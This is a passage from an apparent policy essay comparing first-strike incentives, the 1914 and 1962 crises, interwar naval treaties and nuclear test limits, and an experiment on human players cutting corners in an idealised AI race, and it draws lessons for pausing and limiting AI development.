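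A simple version needs only three numbers. Striking first costs a government *a*, being struck first costs it *b*, and *q* is the chance, in its own estimate, that the other side will strike. If nobody strikes, it loses nothing. Striking costs *a* for certain, while waiting costs *qb* on average, so striking looks better when

q > a/b

If *a* is 60 and *b* is 100, the government will strike once it puts the chance of an attack above 0.6. If losing some of its early warning raises the harm from being struck first to 150, this threshold falls to 0.4. The government might then attack a rival that it thinks probably won't attack, even though neither side's aims have changed. A confrontation is crisis-stable as long as each side's estimate of the chance of being attacked stays below its threshold.

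Similarly, a paused AI developer that would be slow to restart has a higher *b*, so less suspicion is enough to make it resume.

Schelling found that each side's fear doesn't always feed the other's. Suppose peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both know what that chance is. If it is 20 per cent for each, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back, and neither has reason to worry about the other's fear. If one side's chance rises to 80 per cent, the other will attack in self-defence, and the first side, foreseeing this, will attack too. In this example, war becomes certain once either side's chance passes 50 per cent, and until then mutual fear adds nothing to the danger.

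Fear builds on itself when people respond to danger by becoming more likely to attack, without deciding to. A man facing a burglar may get nervous, which makes the burglar more nervous. A military warning system can have the same effect. Its operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane, and reducing one error usually increases the other. If they fear an attack, they will accept weaker evidence of one. That makes a false alarm more likely and gives the other side reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

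Suppose each side starts with a 10 per cent chance of attacking and adds half of whatever chance it sees in the other. Each side's chance rises to 15 per cent, then 17.5, and settles at 20. If each adds four-fifths instead, it settles at 50 per cent. At that level, both would attack deliberately if poor warning set their threshold for striking first at a 40 per cent chance of being attacked, but neither would if good warning raised it to 60 per cent.

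Schelling concluded from this that a government may gain by making its own surprise attacks harder, even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared it to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. The other remedy is to reduce the damage from being struck first. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling wanted nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to fire them at the first alarm "like a match in a fireworks factory".

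### Twelve days in 1914

A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914, and Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia. Russia supported Serbia, Germany supported Austria-Hungary, and France was Russia's ally. All the continental powers depended on mobilisation, which meant calling up reservists and taking them to the frontier by train. Mobilisation could multiply an army's strength in two weeks.

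| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary gives Serbia 48 hours to accept its demands |
| 25–26 July | Russia secretly orders preliminary measures, in telegrams sent between 4 p.m. and 3.26 a.m., and France begins its own |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 29 July | Russia orders mobilisation against Austria-Hungary only |
| 30 July | Russia orders full mobilisation at 6 p.m. |
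| 31 July | Berlin gets reliable confirmation at 11.45 a.m. and orders preliminary mobilisation at 1 p.m. It then gives Russia 12 hours to stand down and France 18 hours to promise neutrality |
| 1 August | France and Germany order full mobilisation, and Germany declares war on Russia |
| 2 August | Germany gives Belgium 12 hours to let its army through |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
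| 4 August | German troops invade Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

In *The Cult of the Offensive*, the political scientist Van Evera (1984) blames much of this haste on a mistaken belief among soldiers and politicians across Europe that attackers had a large advantage. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had actually given that advantage to defenders. If attackers had held it, a small head start could have decided the war. The French commander, Joffre, told his government that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day's delay. A Russian minister warned of "certain catastrophe" if his country mobilised late.

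Van Evera also estimated that a government could gain about two to four days by mobilising first, because rivals usually noticed signs of secret mobilisation within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response in a day or two. At Joffre's rate, France would have lost between 20 and 48 miles of territory in that time, which would have been serious but would hardly have lost it the war. Even at the time, the Prussian war minister thought Germany could safely start mobilising two or three days after Russia, because it would still finish sooner.

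In terms of Schelling's problem, leaders in 1914 overestimated how much they would lose by being struck first. Holsti (1965) points out in *The 1914 Case* that no state could quickly cripple its enemy's ability to hit back. In the last week before the war, however, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could do this and meant to. Holsti concludes that being able to delay a response is not enough. Leaders must also think delay is better than immediate action, and believe that their opponents think so too.

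Germany's position was especially rigid because of Liège, a fortress city in Belgium. Germany planned to defeat France quickly by marching through Belgium, and its army needed the railway junction that Liège controlled. The bridges and tunnels there were useful only if the Germans captured them intact, so troops had to arrive before the Belgians prepared to defend or destroy them. Other countries could mobilise and then wait, but the German plan sent special units across the border as soon as mobilisation began.

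That plan committed Germany to attack, but it could not deter anyone because almost nobody knew about it. To preserve surprise, military planners hid the Liège operation even from the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, and possibly from the Kaiser. The Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, had apparently made the opposite mistake of thinking Russia could mobilise without Germany finding out immediately. He was astonished when the German ambassador turned up the next morning with one of the red posters announcing the mobilisation.

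### Did the timetables take over?

The historian Barbara Tuchman blamed "the pull of military schedules" for drawing Europe into war. Two episodes from 1914 support her. When Russian ministers decided to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, their generals told them that no such plan existed and that improvising one would disrupt the railways needed for any later mobilisation against Germany. The ministers had to choose between retreat and full mobilisation, and chose the latter. On 1 August, the Kaiser asked to send his whole army east and leave France alone. His chief of staff, Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of millions of men.

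Van Evera argues that the plans were so rigid because commanders believed in attack. If they had understood the strength of defence, they could have adopted flexible plans, because the enemy could have gained little from a muddled mobilisation. Jack Snyder, whose research Van Evera draws on, traced the offensive plans to biases in French, German and Russian war planning.

But Van Evera also gives reasons to doubt that the timetables left no choice. Russian generals seem to have exaggerated how hard it would be to mobilise partially because they thought it unwise, and German generals exaggerated how hard it would be to turn their army east. Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilisation, before it knew of the full one. If so, a more flexible Russian plan might not have kept the peace.

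The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that leaders knew mobilisation meant war, and that those who ordered it made a political choice rather than losing control. Some of the evidence supports him. On 29 July, the German foreign secretary, Jagow, warned Russia that mobilising against Austria-Hungary would force Germany to mobilise too. A Russian general in charge of mobilisation later wrote that once the moment was chosen, there was "no going back".

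Some German leaders also expected Russia's army and railways to outgrow Germany's strength by about 1917, and several generals wanted to fight before then. A war fought for fear of being weaker years later is *preventive* rather than preemptive. An extra week of negotiations in July might have calmed people who feared a surprise attack, but it would not have changed Russia's growth. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 1969) describes Bethmann Hollweg's policy as a "calculated risk". Bethmann Hollweg backed a local war against Serbia and accepted the danger of a continental one in the hope of splitting Germany's opponents.

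Governments did not always try to move first. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, in the final days before the war the political need to look like the defender outweighed the military advantage of a sudden strike. The French president kept troops ten kilometres behind the border to avoid an incident, and Russia's mobilisation helped German leaders present the war to their own public as self-defence. The risk of looking like the aggressor gave governments another reason not to strike first, and such reasons make a confrontation more stable.

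Trachtenberg is probably right that the timetables did not determine leaders' decisions. But leaders chose among options that their generals had narrowed, and some misunderstood those options. Bethmann Hollweg did not know that mobilisation included an immediate attack on Liège, and Sazonov thought Russia could mobilise in secret. Van Evera's own verdict that the war was preemptive only "in some modest measure" seems fair.

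Several officials also took steps to stop their own side from turning back. Holsti recounts that once the Tsar agreed to full mobilisation, Sazonov told the chief of the general staff to give his orders, smash his telephone and disappear for the rest of the day. Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise while the German government was belatedly trying to restrain it. In London, Winston Churchill mobilised the navy after the Cabinet refused to approve it. These men mainly took control away from their own leaders. This made retreat harder but, unlike a driver in chicken visibly throwing away his steering wheel, gave their opponents no new reason to yield.

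### A public line and a secret week

On 4 September 1962, President Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union that the "gravest issues" would arise if it put offensive missiles in Cuba. Nine days later he said the United States would do whatever was necessary to protect its security. He was apparently forbidding something he didn't expect the Soviets to do anyway. But Soviet ships were already carrying the missiles, so the warnings came too late to affect the decision to send them.

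American spy planes photographed the missile sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the evidence two days later. He told his advisers that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care. But since he had promised to act, he thought doing nothing would now increase the danger. This is time inconsistency, because a commitment that had seemed to carry almost no risk in September had become very dangerous to keep by October.

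But Kennedy had promised only to act, without saying how or when. For six days he kept the discovery secret. American officials thought they had about ten days before the missiles were ready, and the Soviet leaders had no reason to hurry either as long as they did not know about the discovery. *Coercive Diplomacy* describes how Kennedy's advisers used that time. Many of them wanted an air strike, but their number fell over several days of discussion. Kennedy leaned towards a strike himself, but tried not to let his opinion influence the others and encouraged them to look for alternatives.

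Kennedy later said that if he had been forced to act within the first 24 hours, he would probably have chosen less prudently. Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, did not agree that the extra time improved the decision. In 1969 he still believed that bombing the missile sites had been the only effective method, and that Kennedy had succeeded without it only through remarkable luck.

On 22 October, Kennedy revealed the missiles on television and announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine. An air strike would have required an immediate Soviet response. The blockade gave Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, time to turn his ships around. Kennedy could also choose how strictly to enforce it, and on 25 October he let a Soviet tanker through. But the blockade didn't remove the missiles already in Cuba, where work on the sites continued, so it gave only days of extra time.

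Leaders in 1962 took this time even though a missile could cross the world in about half an hour, while an army in 1914 needed days just to gather at a frontier. How long leaders can deliberate therefore depends on what they expect to lose by waiting and whether they have committed to an immediate response, as well as on the speed of the technology.

### The strike that Kennedy did not order

On 23 October, Kennedy and his advisers agreed that if anyone in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane, American aircraft would attack the anti-aircraft missile site responsible. Kennedy kept the final decision for himself unless his staff could not reach him.

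Four days later, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Several advisers wanted to go ahead with the attack. Kennedy refused to order it that day but left open the possibility of acting later. The next morning, Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

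The Americans had agreed on their response on the assumption that shooting down a plane would be a deliberate Soviet escalation. In fact, Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without permission from Moscow. A reprisal would have killed Soviet soldiers just as Khrushchev was deciding whether to give way, and the Americans did not know that Soviet forces on the island also had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons. An attack might not have led to a wider war, but this is strong evidence that dropping a planned response can prevent an escalation that no leader has chosen.

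Dropping the plan was also fairly easy because it was private, so Kennedy did not break his word to Khrushchev or the American public by waiting. Ignoring his public warnings from September would have been much harder, and he never did. Those warnings had never mentioned an air strike, so he could keep to the limit he had announced and still choose how to respond.

The events of 27 October 1962 are a reason for caution about responses that governments approve beforehand, such as automatic sabotage of a rival's AI project. Requiring a final decision by someone with authority to refuse slows the response, but on that day the decision was worth the delay. The requirement also makes the threat less certain, so an opponent may be more willing to test it.

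The peaceful outcome doesn't mean the danger was small. Allison reports in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Kennedy put the chance of disaster at "between 1 out of 3 and even". In *Driving Toward Nuclear War*, Glaeser (2025) calls it scandalous that the two countries came so close to nuclear war for relatively minor strategic and political gains. Nathan warns in *The Missile Crisis* that people have turned the episode into a misleading model, in which leaders can always manage a crisis by combining force with negotiation.

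### How Holsti compared the two crises

Holsti tried to measure time pressure from the language leaders used. For 1914, he took published diplomatic documents from Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany and Russia. Coders recorded how often the writers treated time as a factor in a decision, whether they were concerned with the immediate or distant future, and which choices they thought they, their allies and their enemies had. He divided the documents into 12 periods with roughly equal amounts of text, then tested whether concern with time was greater from 29 July than in the weeks before.

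Holsti found that time became more prominent as the crisis worsened. Leaders tended to describe their own actions as forced on them and to insist that their enemies were free to choose. When Russia mobilised, the Kaiser wrote, "Then I must mobilize too!" He then told the Tsar that it was still in the Tsar's power to avert disaster. If both sides reason like this, each waits for the other to stop. Leaders may plead necessity to avoid blame, but Holsti found much the same pattern in private documents as in the full set.

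When Holsti later examined October 1962, he found that American leaders had also felt pressed for time. But they looked for ways to reduce that pressure, considered several courses of action, and thought about how much time and room for manoeuvre Khrushchev would need. *Coercive Diplomacy* describes the first week of the crisis similarly. *Beyond the Realist Model*, a set of lecture slides, summarises Holsti's broader argument that stress makes time seem to pass faster and cuts short the search for options. On this view, people can stop deliberating while they still have time.

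*Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (Winter, 2003) also compared the two crises, using documents and newspapers. In 1914, British and German reports exaggerated the other side's language about power and toned down their own side's, which increased the sense of threat. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 showed a contrasting pattern. This supports Holsti's view that perceptions differed between the crises. However, people may have seen each other more clearly in 1962 because their leaders had more time, or seeing each other more clearly may have led the leaders to take more time.

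Two cases are too few to separate the effect of decision time from the effects of other differences. The 1914 crisis involved several great powers with interlocking alliances, while two superpowers made most of the decisions in 1962. Nuclear weapons also made it far clearer how destructive a war would be. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning of Kennedy's advisers and finds that the feasibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was crucial to their choices. Fear of retaliation might have restrained them even if they had had less time to decide.

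The cases aren't independent, either. Kennedy had recently read Tuchman's book about 1914 and was determined not to repeat the mistakes it described. His knowledge of that history may therefore explain part of the difference between the two crises. This offers some hope that leaders can learn from history, but it makes the effect of time harder to measure.

Holsti's hypotheses conflict with an older claim he cites from the sociologist Theodore Abel, that governments decide to fight by calculation, long before war breaks out, and never because of emotional tension. If Abel was right about 1914, German leaders had more or less decided to fight before the frantic language of the last week. Holsti answered doubts about how often his findings would recur by arguing that a social scientist might reject his hypotheses if only one crisis in ten went the way of 1914, but that with nuclear weapons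 one such crisis would be too many. Researchers can at least vary only the deadline in simulated crises, which historians cannot do with real ones.

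## How earlier arms limits held and broke

Leaders in 1914 and 1962 had days to decide whether to keep their commitments. Limits on weapons have to last for years, while each side wonders what the others are building. Governments tried such limits on warships between the world wars and on nuclear tests from 1958. In between, American scientists proposed a pledge against the hydrogen bomb, but their government never offered it to Moscow.

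| Limit | Parties | What the others could see | Permitted way out | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington naval treaty, 1922 | Five powers | Declared ship sizes and dates | Two years' notice | Japan's notice, at the end of 1936 |
| London naval treaty, 1930 (smaller ships) | Britain, the US and Japan | Declared ship details | Extra ships if an outsider's building threatened a party | Expiry at the end of 1936 |
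| London naval treaty, 1936 | Britain, France and the US | Plans, four months before building began | Larger ships after three months' consultation | War in 1939 |
| Hydrogen bomb pledge, proposed in 1949 | None | A test, but not laboratory work | Not specified | Truman's decision in January 1950 |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958 | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union | Most tests, but not preparations | Nothing in writing | A Soviet test on 1 September 1961 |
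| Partial test ban, 1963 | The same three, then many others | Tests above ground or under water | Three months' notice | No end date |

### Ratios for battleships

The Washington treaty stopped a race to build capital ships (battleships and other large gun-carrying warships). It eventually allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and no gun could exceed 16 inches in calibre (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

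The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the American, British and Japanese navies to get rid of ships they already had or were building. They had six months to make most of the surplus ships useless for war and 18 months to finish scrapping them. Scrapping bound a government more tightly than a promise not to build, because one that later regretted the treaty could not quickly replace the ships.

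Under the treaty, each government told the others when it began building a replacement ship and how large the ship would be, but there were no inspectors to check these reports. Any country could leave by giving two years' notice, but its notice would end the treaty for everyone.

On 29 December 1934, Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Hirosi Saito explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system, which kept Japan's fleet permanently smaller than the American and British ones. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American secretary of state, Cordell Hull (1934), regretted the decision but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. Japan's notice broke no promise and gave its rivals two years to prepare.

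### The escalator clause

In 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well. France and Italy could not settle their differences and stayed out of that part of the treaty. This worried Britain, which might have to honour its limits while two Mediterranean navies grew.

The three governments dealt with the problem in Article 21, soon known as the escalator clause. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, a party could exceed its limits if it judged that new warship construction by a country not bound by the limits materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase.

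Britain used the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that were due for scrapping, on top of its limit of 150,000 tons. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) explains that other European navies had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines. The United States did the same as Britain, "very reluctantly". Japan then announced it would keep 11,059 tons of destroyers and 15,598 tons of submarines above its own limits, as Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels* reports. The *Herald* complained that a problem in the Mediterranean had spread to the Pacific.

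The increases were less alarming than this chain suggests, because the three navies were keeping old ships rather than building new ones. The American ambassador reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State* that a British official thought the practical effect of Japan's extra submarines was not very serious.

All three governments also cared about the procedure. Japan had first claimed the submarines as its answer to Britain's destroyers, but the Americans wanted it to make a separate claim under Article 21. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that in December the Americans told a Japanese diplomat that his government was the sole judge of its own security but had to use the article. Japan agreed. On 29 December, two days before the treaty expired, Saito notified Washington that Japan would keep one old cruiser of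 3,120 tons because Britain was keeping five.

The clause therefore let Britain accept limits that France and Italy had refused, and it kept the later increases small and public. But after one party claimed an exemption, the next used it as a reason to claim its own. Japan also gave up little by following the rules on an old cruiser while its designers were secretly working on the largest battleships ever built.

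### A treaty without Japan

The naval treaty of March 1936 set no ratios between the navies. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), the chief American delegate regretted that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty did not reduce total tonnage. Britain, France and the United States still limited the size of each ship and promised to share their building plans every year. None of them could lay a keel until four months after the others had received the ship's details.

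The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, had different ways of releasing parties from its limits for different problems. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not agreed to the lower figure by April 1937. Japan did not agree, so the limit rose automatically. The tonnage limit could rise only under Article 25, although Navy General Board points out that people often assume it rose automatically too. Article 25 applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, then consult them. It could go ahead after three months unless they had agreed otherwise.

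In early 1938, persistent reports claimed that Japan was building oversized ships. On 5 February, the three governments asked Japan for explicit assurances that the reports were false. Britain wrote, in a note quoted by ibiblio, that without such assurances the reports "must be deemed to be authentic". Japan refused to give details and replied that it saw no logic in assuming it was building oversized ships merely because it did not supply information, according to Papers Past's *Details Refused*.

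Hull knew that Japan had a point. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (1938), he admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship above the limits. He would have preferred to use Article 26, which covered any other change of circumstances, but it only let a party change its building programme, not exceed the limits on size. So in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)* he suggested arguing that Japan's silence left the three governments no choice but to accept the reports.

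The treaty powers were right to suspect that Japan was exceeding their limits. In November 1937 it had laid the keel of the *Yamato*, a ship of well over 60,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. According to NavWeaps, the American intelligence officer Edwin Layton still believed the class had 16-inch guns until he questioned a prisoner captured on Saipan in 1944. If the treaty powers had insisted on proof, they would have kept to their limits for years while Japan ignored them. They were able to act without it because Japan stayed silent and they could treat that silence as a breach. If Japan had given a plausible false assurance instead, they might have waited much longer.

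### How far to raise the limit

Britain and the United States gave notice around the end of March. According to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, France said it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher. The same report quotes Japanese naval circles warning that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did. By then Japan had been building the *Yamato* for almost five months.

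Hull wanted no new limit, but the American ambassador, Joseph Kennedy, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British and French wanted one. France feared that without one, other continental powers would build larger ships of every kind. Britain had separate naval agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union, and its officials argued that even a high limit was better than none. Hull accepted a limit, largely because of the British arguments, but would not go below 45,000 tons.

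On 30 June the three governments agreed to the 45,000-ton limit and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Britain signed a similar agreement with Germany on the same day. Duff Cooper, the head of the British navy, told Parliament that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which everyone could agree (Hansard, 1938). He added that Britain would not exceed 40,000 tons for the present, and hoped the other European powers would do the same.

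After Japan left, the remaining powers kept the limits but relaxed them in two steps, first for guns and then for tonnage, and continued to exchange information. They set the new tonnage limit at the size that the least willing party said it needed, so it did little to restrain that party. Little more than a year later, war in Europe allowed the parties to suspend the treaty altogether. The clauses about rivals in AI companies' policies carry the same risk of a relaxed limit that restrains little, but each company can use its clause without negotiating the new level with anyone.

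### The pledge nobody offered

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American aircraft detected the radioactive debris within days, and officials began to argue about a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which might be hundreds of times more powerful. In October, the General Advisory Committee, scientists who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, unanimously opposed such a programme. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee.

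The committee split over how binding the restraint should be. Six members, including Oppenheimer, thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, whatever the Soviet Union did. They hoped this example would help limit war, and argued that America's atomic bombs would be an adequate answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the president to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop it.

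Fermi and Rabi did not think the pledge needed inspectors. Nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb would work without testing it, and they judged that other countries would very probably detect a test. Laboratory work might go unnoticed, but it would not by itself produce a usable weapon. If a country cheated, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi had little time to work out details such as how much research the pledge would allow.

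President Truman never offered to forgo the hydrogen bomb. Dean Acheson, his secretary of state, wondered how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman met Acheson and two other advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, not whether they would stop if the United States did, and decided to go ahead when his advisers said yes.

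The United States tested a thermonuclear device of about ten megatons in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested one of about 400 kilotons with a more limited design, and in 1955 it tested a bomb comparable to the American one.

Historians still disagree about whether Truman missed a chance to prevent a race for the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and pressed on either way. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated. Soviet scientists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since before their first atomic test, so they were not simply reacting to Truman.

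In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued that the United States could safely have delayed developing the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union did not. In November 1952, the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, which was more powerful than the device the Soviet Union tested the following year. York thought that if the Americans had waited for a Soviet test before starting in earnest, they could still have caught up before the difference mattered.

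The two arguments are compatible. Sakharov and Holloway are probably right that Stalin would not have stopped, although Sakharov was a junior scientist at the time and could not know how Stalin would have answered an offer he never received. York's argument requires only that a rival's breach be detected in time to respond. Early restraint can then be worth trying even with an untrustworthy rival, if the side holding back has a good fallback.

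### A pause without a treaty

By 1958, public alarm about radioactive fallout had put pressure on all three nuclear powers to stop testing. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, if the Soviet Union did not test either. Britain made a similar offer.

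The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons twice more in the first days of November 1958. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer to suspend testing, but that it would hold off for the time being. The pause lasted almost three years because he had kept some discretion, whereas an automatic response would have ended it within a week.

The pause became less binding over time. On 29 December 1959, with the talks making little progress, Eisenhower announced that from the new year the United States would consider itself free to resume testing, but would give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western powers did. His commitment was conditional, but the two sides disagreed about which countries counted as Western. France, an American ally that had joined neither the pause nor the talks, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960 and three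 more over the next 14 months. The Soviet Union warned that it might treat French tests as a reason to resume its own.

In July 1961, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would test nuclear weapons again that autumn. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. At the end of August, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, blaming Western threats and the French tests. The first explosion came on 1 September, and more than 50 others followed in about two months, including the largest in history, at around 50 megatons.

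The United States detected the first Soviet test almost at once and carried out a small underground test two weeks later, but it did not begin a major series of atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962. The Soviet Union therefore had nearly eight months to learn from large tests that its rival could not match. The delay came from the American response rather than from what Fudenberg and Koh model as the detection lag, so better detection of explosions would not have helped.

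Lack of preparation explains only part of the eight-month delay. President Kennedy was also reluctant to resume tests that produced fallout, and he sought an agreement first. In a March 1962 speech, he said the United States would never again offer an "uninspected moratorium". He also rejected simply staying ready to test, arguing that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. If he was right, a long pause favours the side that can order its scientists to keep preparing.

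Preparation was hard to forbid, because most of it was ordinary work. Weapons laboratories on both sides stayed open, and designers could improve a bomb on paper without testing it. Los Alamos carried out a few dozen secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which American officials did not regard as weapons tests. The moratorium had no written definition of a test that could have settled whether these experiments counted.

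### A narrower limit that lasted

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned only the nuclear tests that the parties could detect without entering one another's territory. Tests in the atmosphere spread radioactive debris that aircraft could collect far from the test site. Underground tests were harder to identify because small ones could look like earthquakes on a seismograph. American scientists had worked out that a country could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

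The negotiators tried to solve this with inspections on the ground. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven a year, but the Soviet Union feared espionage and would accept no more than three, which it already regarded as a concession. Because they could not agree on a number, the three governments agreed in August to ban tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal if their debris stayed within the testing country's borders.

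The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The US government also promised its generals that it would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, though Kennedy had doubted that it could do so during an informal pause. This readiness reduced what the Soviet Union could gain by resuming tests without warning.

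None of the three original parties to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty has tested in the atmosphere since. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did much less to slow the arms race, because both superpowers went on testing new weapons underground for more than 25 years. France and China did not sign, and France continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and China until 1980. The negotiators got a durable limit by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect, and much of the competition moved underground.

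### How far the comparison with AI goes

The parties to these limits were all governments, and at most five negotiated any one agreement, though many more later joined the 1963 treaty. An AI limit would have to cover several companies in at least two countries. The United States could not control French testing, but it can pass laws for its own developers. A domestic limit would therefore be easier to enforce than the moratorium was, but it would not cover developers abroad.

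A battleship or a nuclear explosion gives outsiders something fairly definite to look for. Even so, Japan hid the size of the *Yamato*, but not that it was building battleships. A large training run resembles an underground test more than an atmospheric one, because from outside it can look like ordinary activity. If negotiators followed the 1963 test ban and limited only what they could verify from a distance, such as the construction of very large data centres, developers would have a reason to seek progress through better algorithms instead.

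The biggest difference between the naval and AI races may be speed. The *Yamato* took about four years to build, so three months of consultation under Article 25 gave a rival little advantage. For an AI developer whose nearest rival is a few weeks behind, the same three months could decide the race. A release clause for AI would need a much shorter wait, which would leave less time to check a report or negotiate a higher limit.

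Scrapping warships has no close equivalent in AI either. A navy that cut up a battleship needed years to replace it, but a company that deletes a model still has the data, code and staff to train it again. A pause in AI development could therefore resemble the moratorium, because each side could improve its methods and gather computing power for when the pause ends. Negotiators could reduce the advantage gained from such preparations by agreeing beforehand which ones are allowed and how quickly each side may return to full speed.

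## How people and language models choose when they fall behind or face a deadline

Experiments on time pressure use games with small stakes, but they let researchers shorten the horizon without shortening deliberation time, or the reverse.

### People in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an online game played for money. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds study participants, and 340 finished. Each person ran a company racing against one other player's. In every round, both players chose at the same time whether to work safely, which moved them one step, or to cut corners, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more points. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Everyone who finished also received a fixed £2, and the bonus for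 points could reach £5.

Cutting corners was risky only for players who won or tied. They could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had cut corners, multiplied by the maximum risk for that race, which was set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and every later round. The expected length was therefore nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly said ten. The actual races averaged 9.6. Players never knew which round would be the last, and from the fifth round onwards they could always expect four more on average.

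Players cut corners in about 56 per cent of their choices after the first round, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers had predicted that people would work more safely at 90. They later added races with a 10 per cent maximum, where a pair does slightly better if both cut corners throughout, and the share rose to 64 per cent. People's willingness to take risks with money, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict who would cut corners.

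The rules of the game partly explain why a high maximum risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent and a rival that always works safely, a player who cuts corners once finishes half a step ahead and wins. The risk of a setback is only 10 per cent (a ninth of 90), so that player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 for never cutting corners. Even in the most dangerous version of the game, a little corner-cutting greatly raises a player's expected score unless the rival responds to it.

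Many players responded to their rival's choices. A player's odds of cutting corners were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. Players who cut corners in the first round were also somewhat more likely to do so later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just worked safely, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of cutting corners by about a quarter, so players who had fallen behind took more risks. But this result was barely significant, and it was not significant when first-round choices were excluded. Among players who had just cut corners themselves, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to do so again. This may be because cutting corners puts a player in the lead, so the leaders include people who do it habitually.

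The researchers explored these patterns after their planned tests had found nothing, so another experiment needs to confirm them. They also did not control the players' moves, so a rival's careless round may have been a reaction to something the player did earlier.

Every race had the same stopping rule, and every player had up to two minutes for each decision, so the experiment can't show the effect of a shorter horizon or less time to think. Players also couldn't make binding pledges or agree on penalties, and the researchers leave commitments and coordinated slowdowns to future work. Their results suggest that a pledge might help if it got both players to start safely, because neither would have an early careless move to copy. But players would still have to keep the pledge despite the large profit from a single unsafe move.

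### Language models in the same race

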